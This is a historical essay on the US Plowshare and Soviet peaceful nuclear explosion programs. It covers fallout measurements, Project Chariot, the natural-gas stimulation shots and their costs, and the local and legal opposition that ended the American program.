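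But better relations would not have removed the technical obstacle. Two friendly governments with every device open to inspection could have made sure that nobody secretly used a finished warhead in a canal project, but they could not have developed new peaceful explosives without learning how to make better weapons. If they had used only old designs, they could have separated peaceful explosions from weapons development fairly well, though the explosions would still have helped weapons laboratories maintain their skills. A capability limit is therefore the only dependable rule under a ban meant to stop weapons development altogether.

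## What the fallout evidence showed and what it changed

Diplomats could dispute an explosion's purpose for years, but anyone with an air filter and a radiation counter could find out whether it had leaked. The AEC kept firing Plowshare shots for almost eleven years after Sedan, which was only the program's second, spread fallout in July 1962. Yet popular histories often treat such measurements as what ended the program. According to HistoryNet, for example, Sedan's fallout led politicians to ask whether Plowshare was worth the environmental damage.

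### Gnome and Sedan

Gnome leaked radiation in front of guests from 13 countries when the plug in the tunnel to the explosive failed. Pell writes that the escaping radiation damaged chemical samplers above the explosion and film in nearby cameras. The AEC replied that the amounts were small. Nordyke calls the leak a public relations disaster.

Sedan was a cratering explosion, so its designers expected a release. The product that matters most for health is iodine-131, which loses half its radioactivity every eight days. It settles on pasture, cows pass it into their milk, and the thyroid gland collects it, so the largest doses go to small children who drink fresh milk. The National Cancer Institute's *History of the Nevada Test Site and Nuclear Testing Background* puts Sedan's release at 880,000 curies of iodine-131. (A curie is 37 billion radioactive decays per second.)

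The same history lists 38 underground tests in Nevada that were designed to be contained but leaked enough radioactive material to be detectable off the site. Together they released about 123,000 curies of iodine, of which 80,000 came from a single weapons test, Baneberry, in December 1970. Sedan, which worked more or less as planned, released seven times as much iodine as the 38 tests combined.

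Sedan also released at least a fifth of the iodine-131 it produced. Its fission yield was less than 30 kt, and a kiloton of plutonium fission produces roughly 150,000 curies of iodine-131, so the explosion produced at most about 4.5 million curies.

This estimate assumes that the fission took place in plutonium, which the government never announced. Beck (1999), in *External Radiation Exposure to the Population of the Continental U.S. from Nevada*, inferred this from the debris. Plutonium and uranium fission produce different ratios of cesium-137 to strontium-90, and the ratio for Sedan implies that about 98 percent of the cesium came from plutonium. Beck had to use this indirect method because the ratios of plutonium to fission products, which would have shown how efficiently each device burned its fuel, were still secret in 1999. Secrecy, which had already made inspection difficult, therefore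 also made it harder to estimate how much fallout had reached people.

### Did Sedan expose 13 million people?

Fallout from Nevada spread across the whole country and nearly everyone received some, so the number of people a test exposed means little without a dose. This applies to the figure often given in popular accounts, that Sedan exposed 13 million Americans to radiation, more than any other test.

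The National Cancer Institute's *Technical Summary* estimated iodine exposures in every county of the contiguous United States from 90 Nevada tests, which accounted for almost 99 percent of the iodine released. Beck used these iodine figures to calculate how much radiation people received from fallout on the ground around them. The average for all the Nevada tests he covered, including Sedan, was about 0.5 millisieverts (mSv), which is what a person gets from natural sources outside the body in one to two years. People in the counties just downwind received more than 3 mSv. Outdoor workers had the highest doses.

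Sedan's share of the total is usually given as a little under 7 percent, about the same as that of George, a weapons test in June 1952. That would make Sedan's average dose about 0.035 mSv, or four to seven weeks of natural background radiation. The 7 percent may also explain the 13 million figure. The United States had about 186 million people in 1962, and 7 percent of that is 13 million, so somebody may have mistaken a share of the dose for a share of the population. This is only a guess, but the 13 million figure shouldn't be repeated as a finding of the dose studies.

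Sedan could still have harmed people despite the low average dose. Beck's dose estimates leave out iodine in milk, and he found that the Nevada tests deposited more short-lived material such as iodine-131 on the United States than the much larger tests in the Pacific and the Soviet Union. The Nevada tests deposited only about a twentieth as much strontium-90 and cesium-137, which last for decades. Averages also don't show the doses received by people with unusual diets. Some Native Americans near the test site, for example, ate rabbits, including the thyroid, where iodine concentrates.

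These estimates came long after Plowshare had ended. The National Cancer Institute published its study in 1997, 35 years after Sedan. The evidence available at the time was narrower. Reynolds Electrical & Engineering Co.'s *The Sedan Event* (1962), a radiation safety report by the AEC's own contractor, covered the test site but not the farms and towns where the cloud went. It was complete by 23 October 1962, and the government sold copies for $1.50.

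### What deeper burial could do

Advocates usually responded to a bad release by burying the next charge deeper. We can check how well this worked with the scaling rule introduced earlier. If the explosion only had to break rock, the energy needed would grow with the volume of the crater, and all lengths would grow with the cube root of the yield. But the explosion must also lift the rock, and a bigger crater means lifting more rock higher. Lifting alone would give a fourth root. Engineers found that an exponent of 1/3.4, between the two, fitted the craters they measured.

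Scaled depth is the depth in metres divided by the yield in kilotons raised to the power 1/3.4. For Chagan, the 140 kt yield gives a divisor of 4.28, so the depth of 178 m becomes a scaled depth of 41.6. For Sary-Uzen, the 1.1 kt yield gives a divisor of 1.03, so the depth of 48 m becomes 46.7. The table applies the same calculation to other shots, using Nordyke's yields and depths.

| Explosion | Yield | Depth | Scaled depth | What escaped |
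|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schooner, 1968 | 30 kt | 111 m | 41 | 15,000 curies of iodine-131 |
| Chagan, 1965 | 140 kt | 178 m | 42 | About 20% of the radioactivity |
| Sary-Uzen, 1965 | 1.1 kt | 48 m | 47 | 3.5% of the radioactivity |
| Sedan, 1962 | 104 kt | 194 m | 49 | At least a fifth of the iodine-131 |
| Palanquin, 1965 | 4.3 kt | 86 m | 56 | A cloud that nearly reached Canada |
| Taiga, 1971 | 3 × 15 kt | 127 m | 57 | Debris that other countries detected |
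| Crystal, 1974 | 1.7 kt | 98 m | 84 | Some radioactive gas |

If we had only Chagan and Sary-Uzen, the rule would look very promising. Sary-Uzen's scaled depth was 12 percent greater than Chagan's, and the share of its radioactivity that escaped was less than a fifth of Chagan's. To match that scaled depth at Chagan, engineers would have had to bury the charge at 200 m, only 22 m deeper than they did.

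Sedan does not fit the rule that a greater scaled depth means a smaller release. Its scaled depth was greater than Sary-Uzen's, yet it released at least a fifth of its iodine. The percentages aren't strictly comparable, because iodine evaporates easily and escapes more readily than most of the debris. Still, a gap that wide suggests that the rock, its water content and the size of the shot matter as much as scaled depth. Scaled depth predicts crater size better. Chagan's crater was 408 m across and 100 m deep, very close to Sedan's, although Chagan was in wet siltstone and Sedan in dry desert soil.

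Palanquin was a clearer warning. In December 1964 the AEC had fired a tiny 0.09 kt explosion called Sulky at a scaled depth of 55, and it only pushed up a mound of broken rock. On 14 April 1965 the AEC fired Palanquin at almost the same scaled depth. Pell reports that it unexpectedly blew out a crater and sent debris about 2,500 m above it. The radiation was higher than predicted, and the cloud nearly drifted into Canada.

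The National Cancer Institute's history lists 910,000 curies of iodine-131 for Palanquin, more than for Sedan. That can't be right, because even if all 4.3 kt came from plutonium fission, the explosion could have made only about 650,000 curies. The 13,000 curies listed for Sulky is also suspicious, since that would be nearly all the iodine-131 that explosion made. The case against Palanquin is based on where its cloud went, so the error in its iodine figure doesn't affect it.

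Reducing the fission in the explosive seems to have helped more than small changes in depth. Chagan released the equivalent of 1.0 to 1.4 kt of fission, a fifth of what its trigger produced. The three low-fission explosives at Taiga produced only about 0.9 kt of fission in total, less than Chagan released. Schooner had 29 percent of Sedan's yield but released less than 2 percent as much iodine. The advocates were right that they could make cratering cleaner, but not clean enough to escape detection, as Taiga showed.

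### Project Chariot

Chariot ran into trouble over fallout before the AEC had fired any Plowshare shot. According to the U.S. Department of Energy's *Chariot, Alaska, Site Fact Sheet*, a field team chose the site for the harbor in 1958, at Cape Thompson on Alaska's northwest coast, about 300 km from Siberia. The original design, according to HistoryNet, used charges totaling 2.4 megatons, with four of 100 kilotons each for a channel and two of 1 megaton each for a basin 6,000 feet (about 1,830 m) long. The AEC later cut this to a harbor 823 m long and 229 m wide.

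The planners reportedly expected to bury the charges 300 to 400 feet down and trap about 95 percent of the radioactivity. The scaling rule makes this combination hard to believe. A 1-megaton charge at 400 feet (122 m) has a scaled depth of 16. It would have had to be buried at 229 m to meet the minimum in the 1976 treaty, and at 356 m to match Sary-Uzen. Either the reported depth is wrong, or the first design would have released far more radioactivity than its planners expected.

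The commercial case for the harbor was also weak. The AEC forecast exports of $176 million a year within 25 years, based mainly on nearby coal and oil, but ice closed the coast for nine months a year. Alaskan politicians liked the idea anyway, and so did the editor of the *Fairbanks News-Miner*, who called a huge nuclear blast "a fitting overture to the new era" opening for the state.

The people of Point Hope, an Inupiat village 32 miles from Cape Thompson, hunted caribou on the land the AEC wanted, but AEC officials repeatedly described the cape as a barren wasteland far from any people. The villagers knew about the fallout from the 1954 Bikini test. They set up a village council and wrote letters asking about the radiation and what right the AEC had to the land. At a meeting in the village in March 1960, a resident, Kitty Kinneeveauk, told AEC representatives, "I'm pretty sure you don't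 like to see your homeland blasted" by people who live elsewhere.

Biologists at the University of Alaska had meanwhile pointed out that Chariot had no plan to study the local ecology. In response, the AEC set up a committee under John Wolfe, an ecologist on its staff, and funded 42 studies of the region, which were published in a 1,200-page volume. Many people regard the volume as the first environmental impact statement, produced before American law required them.

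In their most important finding, the researchers confirmed that radioactivity passed from lichens to caribou to people. Lichens have no roots and take what they need from the air and rain, so they also take up fallout, and they keep it because they grow slowly and live for many years. Caribou eat lichens through the winter, and the people of Point Hope ate caribou. The finding undid the AEC's main argument for the site, that few people lived there, because those few could receive much larger doses than people who lived closer to an explosion and bought their food in a shop.

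Edward Teller's reply to the critics was mostly about whether the way of life that the fallout threatened was worth keeping, a question that radiation measurements could not settle. He told the economist George Rogers, "We are not interested in preserving the Eskimo as a hunter", and said he wanted to give the Eskimo the chance to become a coal miner.

Two of the biologists who objected, William Pruitt and Leslie Viereck, lost their university posts. Cutterlight's *November Light, Old Tikigaq and Project Chariot* (2013), a personal blog, says the university's president, William Wood, fired them. It also credits Howard Rock, an Inupiat co-founder of the newspaper *Tundra Times*, with writing the first letters demanding that the government stop. The blog openly sides with Point Hope and cites no personnel records, so it is weak evidence for how the two men lost their posts.

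The AEC shelved Chariot in 1962 but never formally canceled it. HistoryNet credits the Alaskans and their scientific allies with killing it. They certainly delayed it, and the delay mattered because by the summer of 1962 Sedan had given the AEC a large crater to measure in Nevada, where it needed nobody's permission. The project also had little economic value. The biologists and villagers probably did stop the harbor, but the AEC had unusually little reason to build it.

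People at Point Hope later had further reason to distrust the AEC. In 1992 Dan O'Neill, a researcher at the University of Alaska, obtained documents about a secret burial at Cape Thompson. The Los Angeles Times (1992) reported that in 1962 scientists had buried about 15,000 pounds of soil there, contaminated with fallout from a Nevada explosion (Sedan, by most accounts). Some residents feared the contamination had affected their health, though the newspaper found little evidence that it had. The Anchorage Daily News' *Project Chariot cleanup proceeds, but community doubts linger* (2014) describes crews removing the last pipes and wires from the tundra more than fifty years after the project. Point Hope's mayor, Jack Schaefer, still called it "a cover-up".

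### What leaked in the Soviet Union

Both Japanese and American instruments detected Chagan's debris over Japan. The US government may have stopped pursuing the matter because it did not want a strict ruling on debris that crossed borders. The AEC was planning cratering explosions of its own and fired one, Palanquin, three months after Chagan.

Radiation was far more serious at the crater itself. Several days after the explosion, the lip measured 20 to 30 roentgens an hour, enough to give a person a dangerous dose within a few hours. By the 1990s this had fallen to 2.6 milliroentgens an hour, still more than a hundred times the natural level, though radiation was normal 150 m away. The drop casts doubt on Nordyke's statement that most of the early radiation came from cobalt-60. Cobalt-60 takes more than five years to lose half its strength, so if it had been the main source, the lip should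 still have measured several hundred milliroentgens an hour after thirty years. Unless erosion removed much of the cobalt or fresh soil buried it, shorter-lived material must have supplied most of the early dose.

Taiga also contaminated land well beyond its crater. Nordyke reports that a person up to about 25 km downwind would have received at least half a rem (5 mSv) in the first year, and half a rem is ten times the average American dose from all the Nevada tests. After Taiga, Soviet engineers fired only two more excavation shots, both of 1.7 kt and both in 1974.

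Contained explosions released much less radioactivity, but some still leaked. Radioactive gas escaped at 26 Soviet sites, mostly when crews drilled back into the cavity or when industry began to use it. Nordyke counts five contained explosions that leaked promptly. The worst was Kraton-3, a seismic survey shot fired on 24 August 1978 in Siberia, 120 km from the village of Aikhal. Some of the frozen ground around the hole had melted while the crew was drilling or plugging it. The seal failed at the moment of the explosion, and steam and radioactive material shot into the air. The wind carried measurable radioactivity 150 km over uninhabited forest and tundra. In 1990 surveyors still found 1 milliroentgen an hour beside the hole and up to 0.2 at a distance of 5 km. Crews then cleaned up the area and set a 2-km exclusion zone.

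The count of five looks too low. It leaves out the first explosion in the phosphate mine on the Kola peninsula, in September 1972, although Nordyke himself writes that gas leaked immediately afterward and reached the city of Kirovsk, about 21 km away. He puts the exposure there at 30 to 40 milliroentgens, about a tenth of a normal year's dose. The release from Kraton-3 was much larger, but it passed over empty land.

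The site surveys that Nordyke reports date from the early 1990s, and many of the figures came from the ministry that had inherited the program. According to the surveys, radiation was normal outside the fenced or industrial areas at every contained site except Kraton-3 and Crystal, the dam experiment. Half of any cesium-137 or strontium-90 decays in about thirty years, so a little under half of what the surveyors found in 1990 should remain in 2026. It may not be in the same place, because water can move it, as it did at the Grifon oil field.

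### When the measurements changed a decision

Fallout measurements changed how both countries built and fired their explosives. Both developed low-fission devices for digging, and after Sedan the AEC fired no cratering shot above 30 kt. In each country, the people who received the bad measurements also wanted to continue the program, and they treated fallout as an engineering problem. This was reasonable up to a point, since radioactive releases did fall.

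It also meant that no single result could count against the whole idea. The presidential commission on the Central American canal studied the likely fallout and found that up to 30,000 people might have to leave their homes. Yet it said it was confident that the radioactive effects could be kept insignificant. Pell regards the commission's fallout maps as an illusion of control, because Palanquin had shown how badly such predictions could fail. Her argument is the stronger one. The commission needed forecasts for a long series of shots that would take years, and the AEC had misjudged the clouds from two of its first four craters.

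Chariot differed in several ways. The evidence came before the explosion, when little would be lost by stopping. Some of the people who gathered it did not depend on Plowshare's success and were willing to speak publicly even though it hurt their careers. The evidence also concerned particular people, who had a claim to the land and could object for themselves. The AEC paid for the studies, so independent funding was not essential. It probably mattered more that the AEC could not keep the findings, or the researchers, inside the program.

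None of this was true in the Soviet Union. The people of Kirovsk could not protest about the gas in 1972 because they had not heard of it. Environmental groups there called for an end to such explosions once the facts came out in the late 1980s and early 1990s, and the mine site closed in 1992, but the program had already stopped. Contamination evidence therefore explains very little about why the program ended. Foreign governments had evidence much earlier, from Chagan and Taiga, but could only complain.

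In the United States, the fallout evidence weakened Plowshare slowly. Sedan's cloud did not stop the AEC from firing five more cratering shots by the end of 1968, but the evidence gave opponents facts to use and made each new assurance harder to believe. Measurements of tritium in natural gas hurt Plowshare most directly. The traces were much smaller than Sedan's cloud, but they mattered more because regulators could forbid the sale of the gas and customers could refuse to burn it.

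## Cost or opposition: what ended the American program

According to the U.S. Department of Energy's own history, Plowshare ended "under the pressure of economic and environmental concerns". That is probably true, but it leaves open how much each mattered. Cost may have been enough to end the program even if nobody had minded the explosions, or opposition may have been enough even if the gas had been cheap.

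### The canal commission

President Lyndon Johnson appointed the Atlantic-Pacific Interoceanic Canal Study Commission in 1965, and it considered routes through Panama, Colombia, Costa Rica and Nicaragua. In December 1970 it advised the government not to count on nuclear excavation.

Cost doesn't explain this advice very well, since cheap digging was the reason for considering nuclear explosives. The AEC had not shown that they worked on the scale of a canal. Its only nuclear experiment with a row of charges, Buggy, had used five 1.1 kt charges, and a canal would have needed hundreds of much larger ones.

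The opposition that mattered was mostly foreign. Pell writes that the risk of fallout in other countries made existing political objections worse. By 1967 American and Panamanian negotiators had drafted three treaties, one of which would have let the United States build and operate a sea-level canal, but the treaties were never ratified. Nordyke adds that Americans were becoming more sensitive to contamination. Nuclear excavation had depended on one very large customer, the canal project, and the AEC phased out the work in the early 1970s after the canal's planners decided not to wait for the technology.

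### Three gas shots

Natural gas was a better test of whether PNEs could pay, because companies invested their own money in it. The Rocky Mountains hold a great deal of gas in "tight" rock, through which it hardly flows. A nuclear explosion would in effect widen a well from several inches to several hundred feet. In 1974 the General Accounting Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, reviewed the experiments at the request of Senator Gale McGee of Wyoming. The table gives its figures for gas and for cost, which excludes the nuclear material and federal employees' pay.

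| | Gasbuggy, 1967 | Rulison, 1969 | Rio Blanco, 1973 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explosives | 29 kt | 40 kt | Three of 33 kt |
| Total cost | $5.7 million | $8 million | $8.4 million |
| Companies' share | 40% | 80% | 85% |
| Gas predicted before the shot | 3.7 billion cubic feet | 1.7 to 7.1 billion | 20 to 25 billion |
| Estimate after testing | 0.9 billion | 2 to 6 billion | None by early 1974 |

Gasbuggy was meant to test whether the method worked and how radioactive the gas would be. The well was expected to yield over five times as much gas in 20 years as ordinary wells nearby, but only a quarter of what the sponsors had predicted. Ordinary gas from the region cost about 23 cents per thousand cubic feet at the wellhead. At that price, all of Gasbuggy's gas was worth about $207,000, less than 4 percent of the experiment's cost. The gas also contained tritium. A Livermore representative had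 warned before the shot that the gas would have to be diluted with clean gas before people could use it freely.

Project Rulison applied the method to a deeper formation in western Colorado and increased the expected gas recovery about fivefold. At 23 cents, the gas was worth between $460,000 and $1.4 million. A National Science Foundation study cited by Distillations gave a similar value, $1.5 million at most, and put the project's cost at nearly $11 million.

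GAO's findings contradict Pell's statement that the AEC would not let Austral Oil sell this gas. As of 1974 nobody had applied to sell it, so the AEC had neither allowed nor forbidden the sale. Its regulators therefore had not overruled the officials promoting the program. An official at one interested gas company said the company would apply only when commercial development looked imminent.

Rio Blanco mattered most for the economics. AEC officials told GAO they had believed before Gasbuggy that one explosive per well would not pay. At Rio Blanco they fired three at once, stacked vertically, to break a much thicker layer of rock. Gas testing began on 14 November 1973, but six days later the engineers stopped it to change equipment and study a rapid fall in pressure. Only the top chimney was producing gas. (Pell says the top chimney was the one with no gas, but GAO was writing within months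 of the test and had the AEC's records.) The discovery of cesium-137 later stopped the burning of test gas, and strontium-90 was also found in 1974. Time magazine had written in 1973 that the AEC might have to admit that nuclear blasting for gas was "neither economical nor practical".

Companies paid a growing share of the cost of these experiments. The Rulison contract assigned them 90 percent, though GAO put the share they paid at 80 percent. By 1973 the program could hardly continue unless companies were willing to lose money on the next shot, and after Rio Blanco they had little reason to do so.

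### What the $82 million bought

The Department of Energy says that by 1974 about $82 million had been spent on using nuclear explosions to produce natural gas, and that 25 years of gas sales would recover only 15 to 40 percent of that money. The Nevada National Security Site repeated both figures in a 2022 fact sheet. Neither gives a source.

GAO's accounts suggest that the $82 million combines government and company spending. The AEC estimated that it had spent $33.7 million on the technique in fiscal years 1964 to 1973, and that companies had spent about $46 million. These add up to $79.7 million, and some further spending in 1974 would bring the total to about $82 million. The three experiments cost $22 million, and most of the rest went into research, device development and company staff.

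A return of 15 to 40 percent on $82 million is $12.3 million to $32.8 million, which leaves a loss of $49 million to $70 million. Even this return looks too high. If Rio Blanco had produced everything the AEC predicted, the three wells would have yielded 23 to 32 billion cubic feet of gas. The companies would have needed a price of about 54 cents per thousand cubic feet to earn $12.3 million from the lower amount, and about $1.03 to earn $32.8 million from the higher amount. Someone who expected gas prices to rise steeply could defend those prices. But Rio Blanco did not produce as predicted, and the gas from the other two wells was worth at most $1.6 million at 23 cents, or 2 percent of the investment.

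Judging the program by this sum is a little unfair, though. Companies don't expect the first experiments with a new technique to pay for themselves, and the AEC said it had not designed these experiments to prove commercial feasibility. A company deciding whether to continue in 1974 would have cared more about what gas from the next thousand wells would cost.

### Hydraulic fracturing

The rival method was hydraulic fracturing, in which engineers pump fluid into a well under high pressure to crack the rock, with sand or similar particles to hold the cracks open. Companies had used it on thousands of wells, but not successfully in the deep, tight rock of the Rockies. There it would need far more fluid than usual, and some clays in the rock swelled when wet and blocked the gas.

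In April 1973 a task force of federal officials, academics and gas company representatives compared the two methods. They thought either might recover up to 300 trillion cubic feet of Rocky Mountain gas, more than twelve times the country's production in 1972. GAO then changed the assumptions to see how far the costs would move. These are the results for the Green River Basin in Wyoming in 1980, per thousand cubic feet at the wellhead, assuming a 15 percent return for investors:

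| Assumptions | Nuclear | Hydraulic |
|---|---|---|
| Task force estimate | $0.66 | $0.63 |
| GAO's best case | $0.51 | $0.63 |
| GAO's worst case | $1.10 | $0.89 |

The nuclear estimate of 66 cents leaves out about 10 cents for equipment to cool the gas, remove carbon dioxide and dispose of radioactive water. It also uses the AEC's 1964 price of $450,000 for a 100-kt explosive, which nobody had updated in a decade. Each $50,000 increase in that price would have added about 4 cents to the cost of the gas. A bigger worry was that the cracks made by the explosion might slowly close. A Bureau of Mines official thought this might already be happening at Gasbuggy and Rulison, but AEC officials disagreed.

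Hydraulic fracturing was probably slightly cheaper than the nuclear method, but this was only an estimate, because nobody had yet tried large-scale fracturing in these basins. The AEC's chairman complained to GAO, with some justification, that the nuclear method looked worse partly because so little research had been done on fracturing. Both methods also looked cheaper than making gas from coal, which the forecasters expected to cost $1.05 to $1.40 in 1980. The country was short of gas, and the shortage was expected to grow.

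Cheaper technology had not overtaken Plowshare when the explosions stopped. Drillers eventually used hydraulic fracturing to produce gas from these basins, but mostly long afterward. In 1974, the government and the companies had a choice between two uncertain methods with similar estimated costs, and they put their new money into the one that did not use nuclear explosives. Congress gave the AEC itself $800,000 to evaluate hydraulic fracturing, and the AEC planned a test near the Rio Blanco site.

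### Project Ketch

Opposition had its clearest success in Pennsylvania. Columbia Gas and the AEC wanted to set off a 24 kt nuclear explosion about 1,000 m under Sproul State Forest and store gas in the resulting chimney. The AEC called the area a "hole in the map", although Pennsylvania State University was 48 km away and several towns were closer. Maurice Goddard, who ran the state's Department of Forests and Waters, wrote in support of the project in August 1967 because he expected the state to need twice as much piped gas by the end of the century.

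The resistance came from people who lived nearby. A county labor union presented the 4,600-signature petition to the county commissioners, and a group called People Against Ketch printed pamphlets and led a caravan of cars to the site. In April 1968, an audience at Penn State questioned the sponsors for more than three and a half hours. One engineering professor noted privately that the objections seemed to rest on "fear of the unknown—or partially understood". Within three months, Columbia Gas withdrew its application to lease the forest land.

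Fear was only part of the reason for local opposition to Ketch. A local newspaper editorial compared the promised economic gains to those of strip mining twenty years earlier, which had left taxpayers to repair the damage. Ketch offered the area a handful of jobs and no commitment to use the gas store. People who stood to gain more might have tolerated more risk, so weak benefits probably strengthened the opposition.

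Opposition is by far the best explanation for Columbia's withdrawal, though weak economics could also have made it easier to leave. Morgenstern and Heiss had found that a nuclear store of this size would cost more per unit of gas than the ordinary stores they compared it with. But the company had worked on Ketch for about three years despite that, and the economics are not known to have changed between the forum and the withdrawal. The company was not reacting to a disappointing test either, because the AEC had not set off an explosion at the site.

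### The Rulison lawsuits

Opponents of Rulison were just as determined, and brought three lawsuits before the shot. One came from people who owned property about 3 to 30 miles away, one from an environmental coalition, the Colorado Open Space Coordinating Council, and one from a local district attorney. One of the opponents' lawyers, Richard Lamm, was elected governor of Colorado in 1974. The federal district court refused to stop the explosion, an appeals court agreed, and the AEC detonated the device on 10 September 1969.

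The plaintiffs then tried to stop the AEC from flaring the gas, or burning it off at the well to measure the flow, which would release its radioactivity into the air. The judge ruled against them in March 1970, and his reasoning in *Crowther v. Seaborg* (Arraj, 1970) depended on the size of the dose. A medical witness for the defense put the largest dose anyone would receive at 0.0025 rem. The federal limit for a member of the public was 0.5 rem a year, 200 times as much. The plaintiffs argued that this limit was ten times too high, citing work by Arthur Tamplin, a biophysicist at Livermore's parent laboratory. But Tamplin's estimates were based on much larger doses, and the judge found no proof of harm at the levels in dispute.

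Arraj left it to Congress to decide whether the country needed the gas enough to justify the risk. The court considered only whether the AEC was following its safety standards, so the AEC could win even if the project made no economic sense.

Arraj rejected the defendants' argument that the plaintiffs had no right to sue, which made later challenges easier. The court also kept the case open to supervise the flaring. According to *The Project Rulison Decision*, an account on the website of a lawyer for the plaintiffs, it ordered the AEC to send its monitoring data to the state health department. But the lawsuits did not prevent the explosion or the flaring, or shrink the program. AEC spending on nuclear gas production rose from $2.3 million in fiscal 1969 to $6.8 million in fiscal 1972.

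### Who had to give permission

The main difference between Ketch and Rulison was whether opponents could withhold something the project needed. Columbia Gas still needed a lease on state forest land for Ketch. Austral already had its lease for Rulison, and Pell writes that it needed no state approval. The projects differed in other ways too, so two cases can't prove that this difference was the main one, but events in Colorado over the next five years support that view.

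In November 1969, two months after Rulison, the AEC's general counsel told Congress that a commercial program would apparently be immune from state and local regulation. About a year later, AEC chairman Glenn Seaborg promised Colorado's governor that no Rio Blanco explosion would take place without the agreement of state officials. His successor, James Schlesinger, repeated the promise in January 1973 but described it as a courtesy, not a legal right. GAO does not explain why the AEC gave the state a veto that it thought the law did not require, but the uproar over Rulison is a likely reason.

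The National Environmental Policy Act also took effect in January 1970. It required federal agencies to publish an environmental impact statement before any major action and to invite public comment, but it gave the public no veto. For Rio Blanco, the AEC's statement predicted that the most exposed people would receive less than 1 percent of their natural background dose, and the AEC went ahead. But it had to disclose the risks and let the public respond. According to the Environmental Law Reporter's *Project Rio Blanco Goes Ahead Despite Environmental Challenges* (1973), opponents raised many objections during the comment period and again at a Senate hearing. Environmental groups also sued in state court over a permit to dispose of radioactive waste.

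They lost that case too, but the ruling was still useful. The Colorado Legislative Council's *An Analysis of 1974 Ballot Proposals* (1974) explains that the company running Rio Blanco had argued that Colorado had no power to regulate the project. On 19 May 1973, two days after the explosion, the court found the permits valid but ruled that the state did have this power.

The next year Colorado voters took the decision away from state officials. The Colorado Constitution's *Article 26* (1974) forbids anyone to detonate a nuclear explosive in the state, or to place one in the ground for that purpose, unless voters have first approved that particular detonation. It also requires proof of enough money to compensate people for damage. The amendment passed by 399,818 votes to 291,284, or 57.85 percent, according to Ballotpedia's *Colorado Amendment 10, Prohibit Nuclear Device Detonation Initiative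 (1974)*. (Ballotpedia dates the vote to 4 November 1974, but the constitution gives 5 November, which was Election Day.) At about the same time, the AEC disclosed that radioactive cesium had accidentally escaped at Rio Blanco, according to the newspaper item *Colorado To Vote On Nuclear Blasts*.

Opponents of the amendment called it a moratorium disguised as an election rule. According to the Colorado Legislative Council's summary, they argued that to get a vote, a company would have to collect more than 50,000 signatures or persuade the legislature to put the question on the ballot, and that no investor would pay for a project with such uncertain prospects. They were probably right about the effect, but a court might have found that federal law overrode it. The amendment also covered only Colorado, which had about a third of the gas the task force wanted to reach. And it came eighteen months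 after the last explosion, so it can't be why the explosions stopped.

### Schlesinger's objection

According to Nordyke, Schlesinger objected that PNEs would pay only if a country used them at a great many sites. This objection connects cost with opposition. A single gas well can't repay years of research, so the method needed a large program. But every new site would give its neighbors a reason to object, and the program would need permission each time.

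The task force calculated that a gas program would need 5,680 wells and 29,680 explosives of 100 kt each over 35 to 65 years, or between 450 and 850 explosions a year. The program would have passed 1,054 explosions, the number of nuclear tests the United States conducted in its entire history, in its second or third year.

GAO reported that for the Rio Blanco shot, everyone within about 7.5 miles had to leave, and people up to 14.5 miles away had to stay out of buildings during the explosion. The AEC also evacuated all eight mines within 53 miles. In a commercial program, explosives in each well would go off one after another, 5 to 30 minutes apart. AEC information suggested that safety measures might last 30 hours or more, up to four times a year, though officials later said they expected eight hours at most.

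Compensating neighbors for damage was cheap. After Rulison, people filed 359 damage claims, and the AEC settled 326 of them for a total of $155,676, about 2 percent of the project's cost. For Rio Blanco, the company spent $142,500 on bracing buildings beforehand, and by December 1973 the settled claims came to about $39,000. If these had been its only costs, the program could have afforded to compensate many neighbors. Getting their consent was harder, and paying for cracked plaster did not reassure people who were worried about radiation.

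Removing the radiation might have satisfied the neighbors, but it would have been expensive and made the gas harder to sell. The AEC found that alternatives to flaring at Rio Blanco would have more than doubled the cost of the experiment. The water that came up with the gas was expected to contain 20 to 150 times as much tritium as the accepted standard for drinking water. The task force proposed piping the water as far as 200 miles away, but Livermore officials thought that too expensive.

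A small risk per shot also mattered more with so many shots. In 1972 the AEC's own General Advisory Committee praised the safety of underground weapons testing but said the risks would certainly be larger with 30,000 explosives. If one shot in a thousand leaked, there would be about thirty leaks. The gas explosives would be much deeper than most weapons tests, which made a leak less likely, but nobody had fired enough of them to know how much less.

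Producing the gas could also conflict with another industry, because the same land held oil shale. The Department of the Interior had not estimated how much oil the shale could produce, but one of its officials believed that the richest deposits could yield 300 billion barrels, with about six times the energy of all the gas the task force hoped to produce. In February 1974 the department told GAO that nuclear blasting should not take place before or during oil-shale mining, because it might collapse the mines. The AEC disagreed, but the department managed mineral development on the federal land that covered about three-quarters of the gas, so its objection carried more weight than a petition. The objection was also economic, which shows how hard it is to separate cost from opposition.

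### What historians have concluded

Writers on Plowshare weigh the causes differently. Benjamin Sovacool, a social scientist who studies energy, argues that the main problem was radioactive gas, which consumers rejected. Kaufman describes opposition from a wider coalition of officials, scientists, businesspeople and citizens, as well as skeptical politicians, pressure to stop nuclear testing and a shortage of federal money. Nordyke says that by the early 1970s it was difficult or impossible to get the public to accept any product containing even a little radioactivity, and that the prospect of hundreds of wells over several decades daunted possible sponsors.

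Sovacool's version needs a qualification, because the gas was never put on sale and no household had the chance to refuse it. Livermore calculated that people burning it, mixed with ordinary gas, would receive a radiation dose less than 1 percent of what they got from background sources. The companies didn't sell it because they reasonably expected customers to refuse it. In 1976 an official of the Energy Research and Development Administration said public acceptance had "never been favorable" and was now "downright hostile". Still, the companies' forecast is weaker evidence of public opposition than an actual boycott would have been.

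Nordyke's account fits the events best, even though he had worked on the program and had some reason to blame public attitudes instead of his colleagues' results. But he gives too little weight to the failure at Rio Blanco, where the three chimneys did not connect. Protesters did not cause that failure, and it came a year before the Colorado vote. It cast doubt on using several explosives in one well, which was supposed to make nuclear gas profitable.

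Rio Blanco's failure also triggered a condition the AEC had already accepted. In February 1973, before the explosion, the AEC's chairman and the secretary of the interior had written to Colorado's governor that they would consider further gas shots only if a full assessment of Rio Blanco gave "strong assurance" that the method was valid and safe for the environment. When the gas failed to flow, the participants planned only minimal further tests because they expected little more funding. The Department of the Interior told GAO it was difficult to see how such a program could provide the required assurance.

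Poor results therefore stopped the explosions, and opposition made it unlikely that anyone would pay to improve them. If Rio Blanco had not failed, the AEC might have fired at least one more shot, as it had after Rulison. Without the opposition, a disappointing experiment during a gas shortage would probably have led to another, as Gasbuggy's disappointing results had. The nearly equal cost estimates support this reading. Hydraulic fracturing was also unproven in the Rockies, but its sponsors did not have to win over voters for every well.

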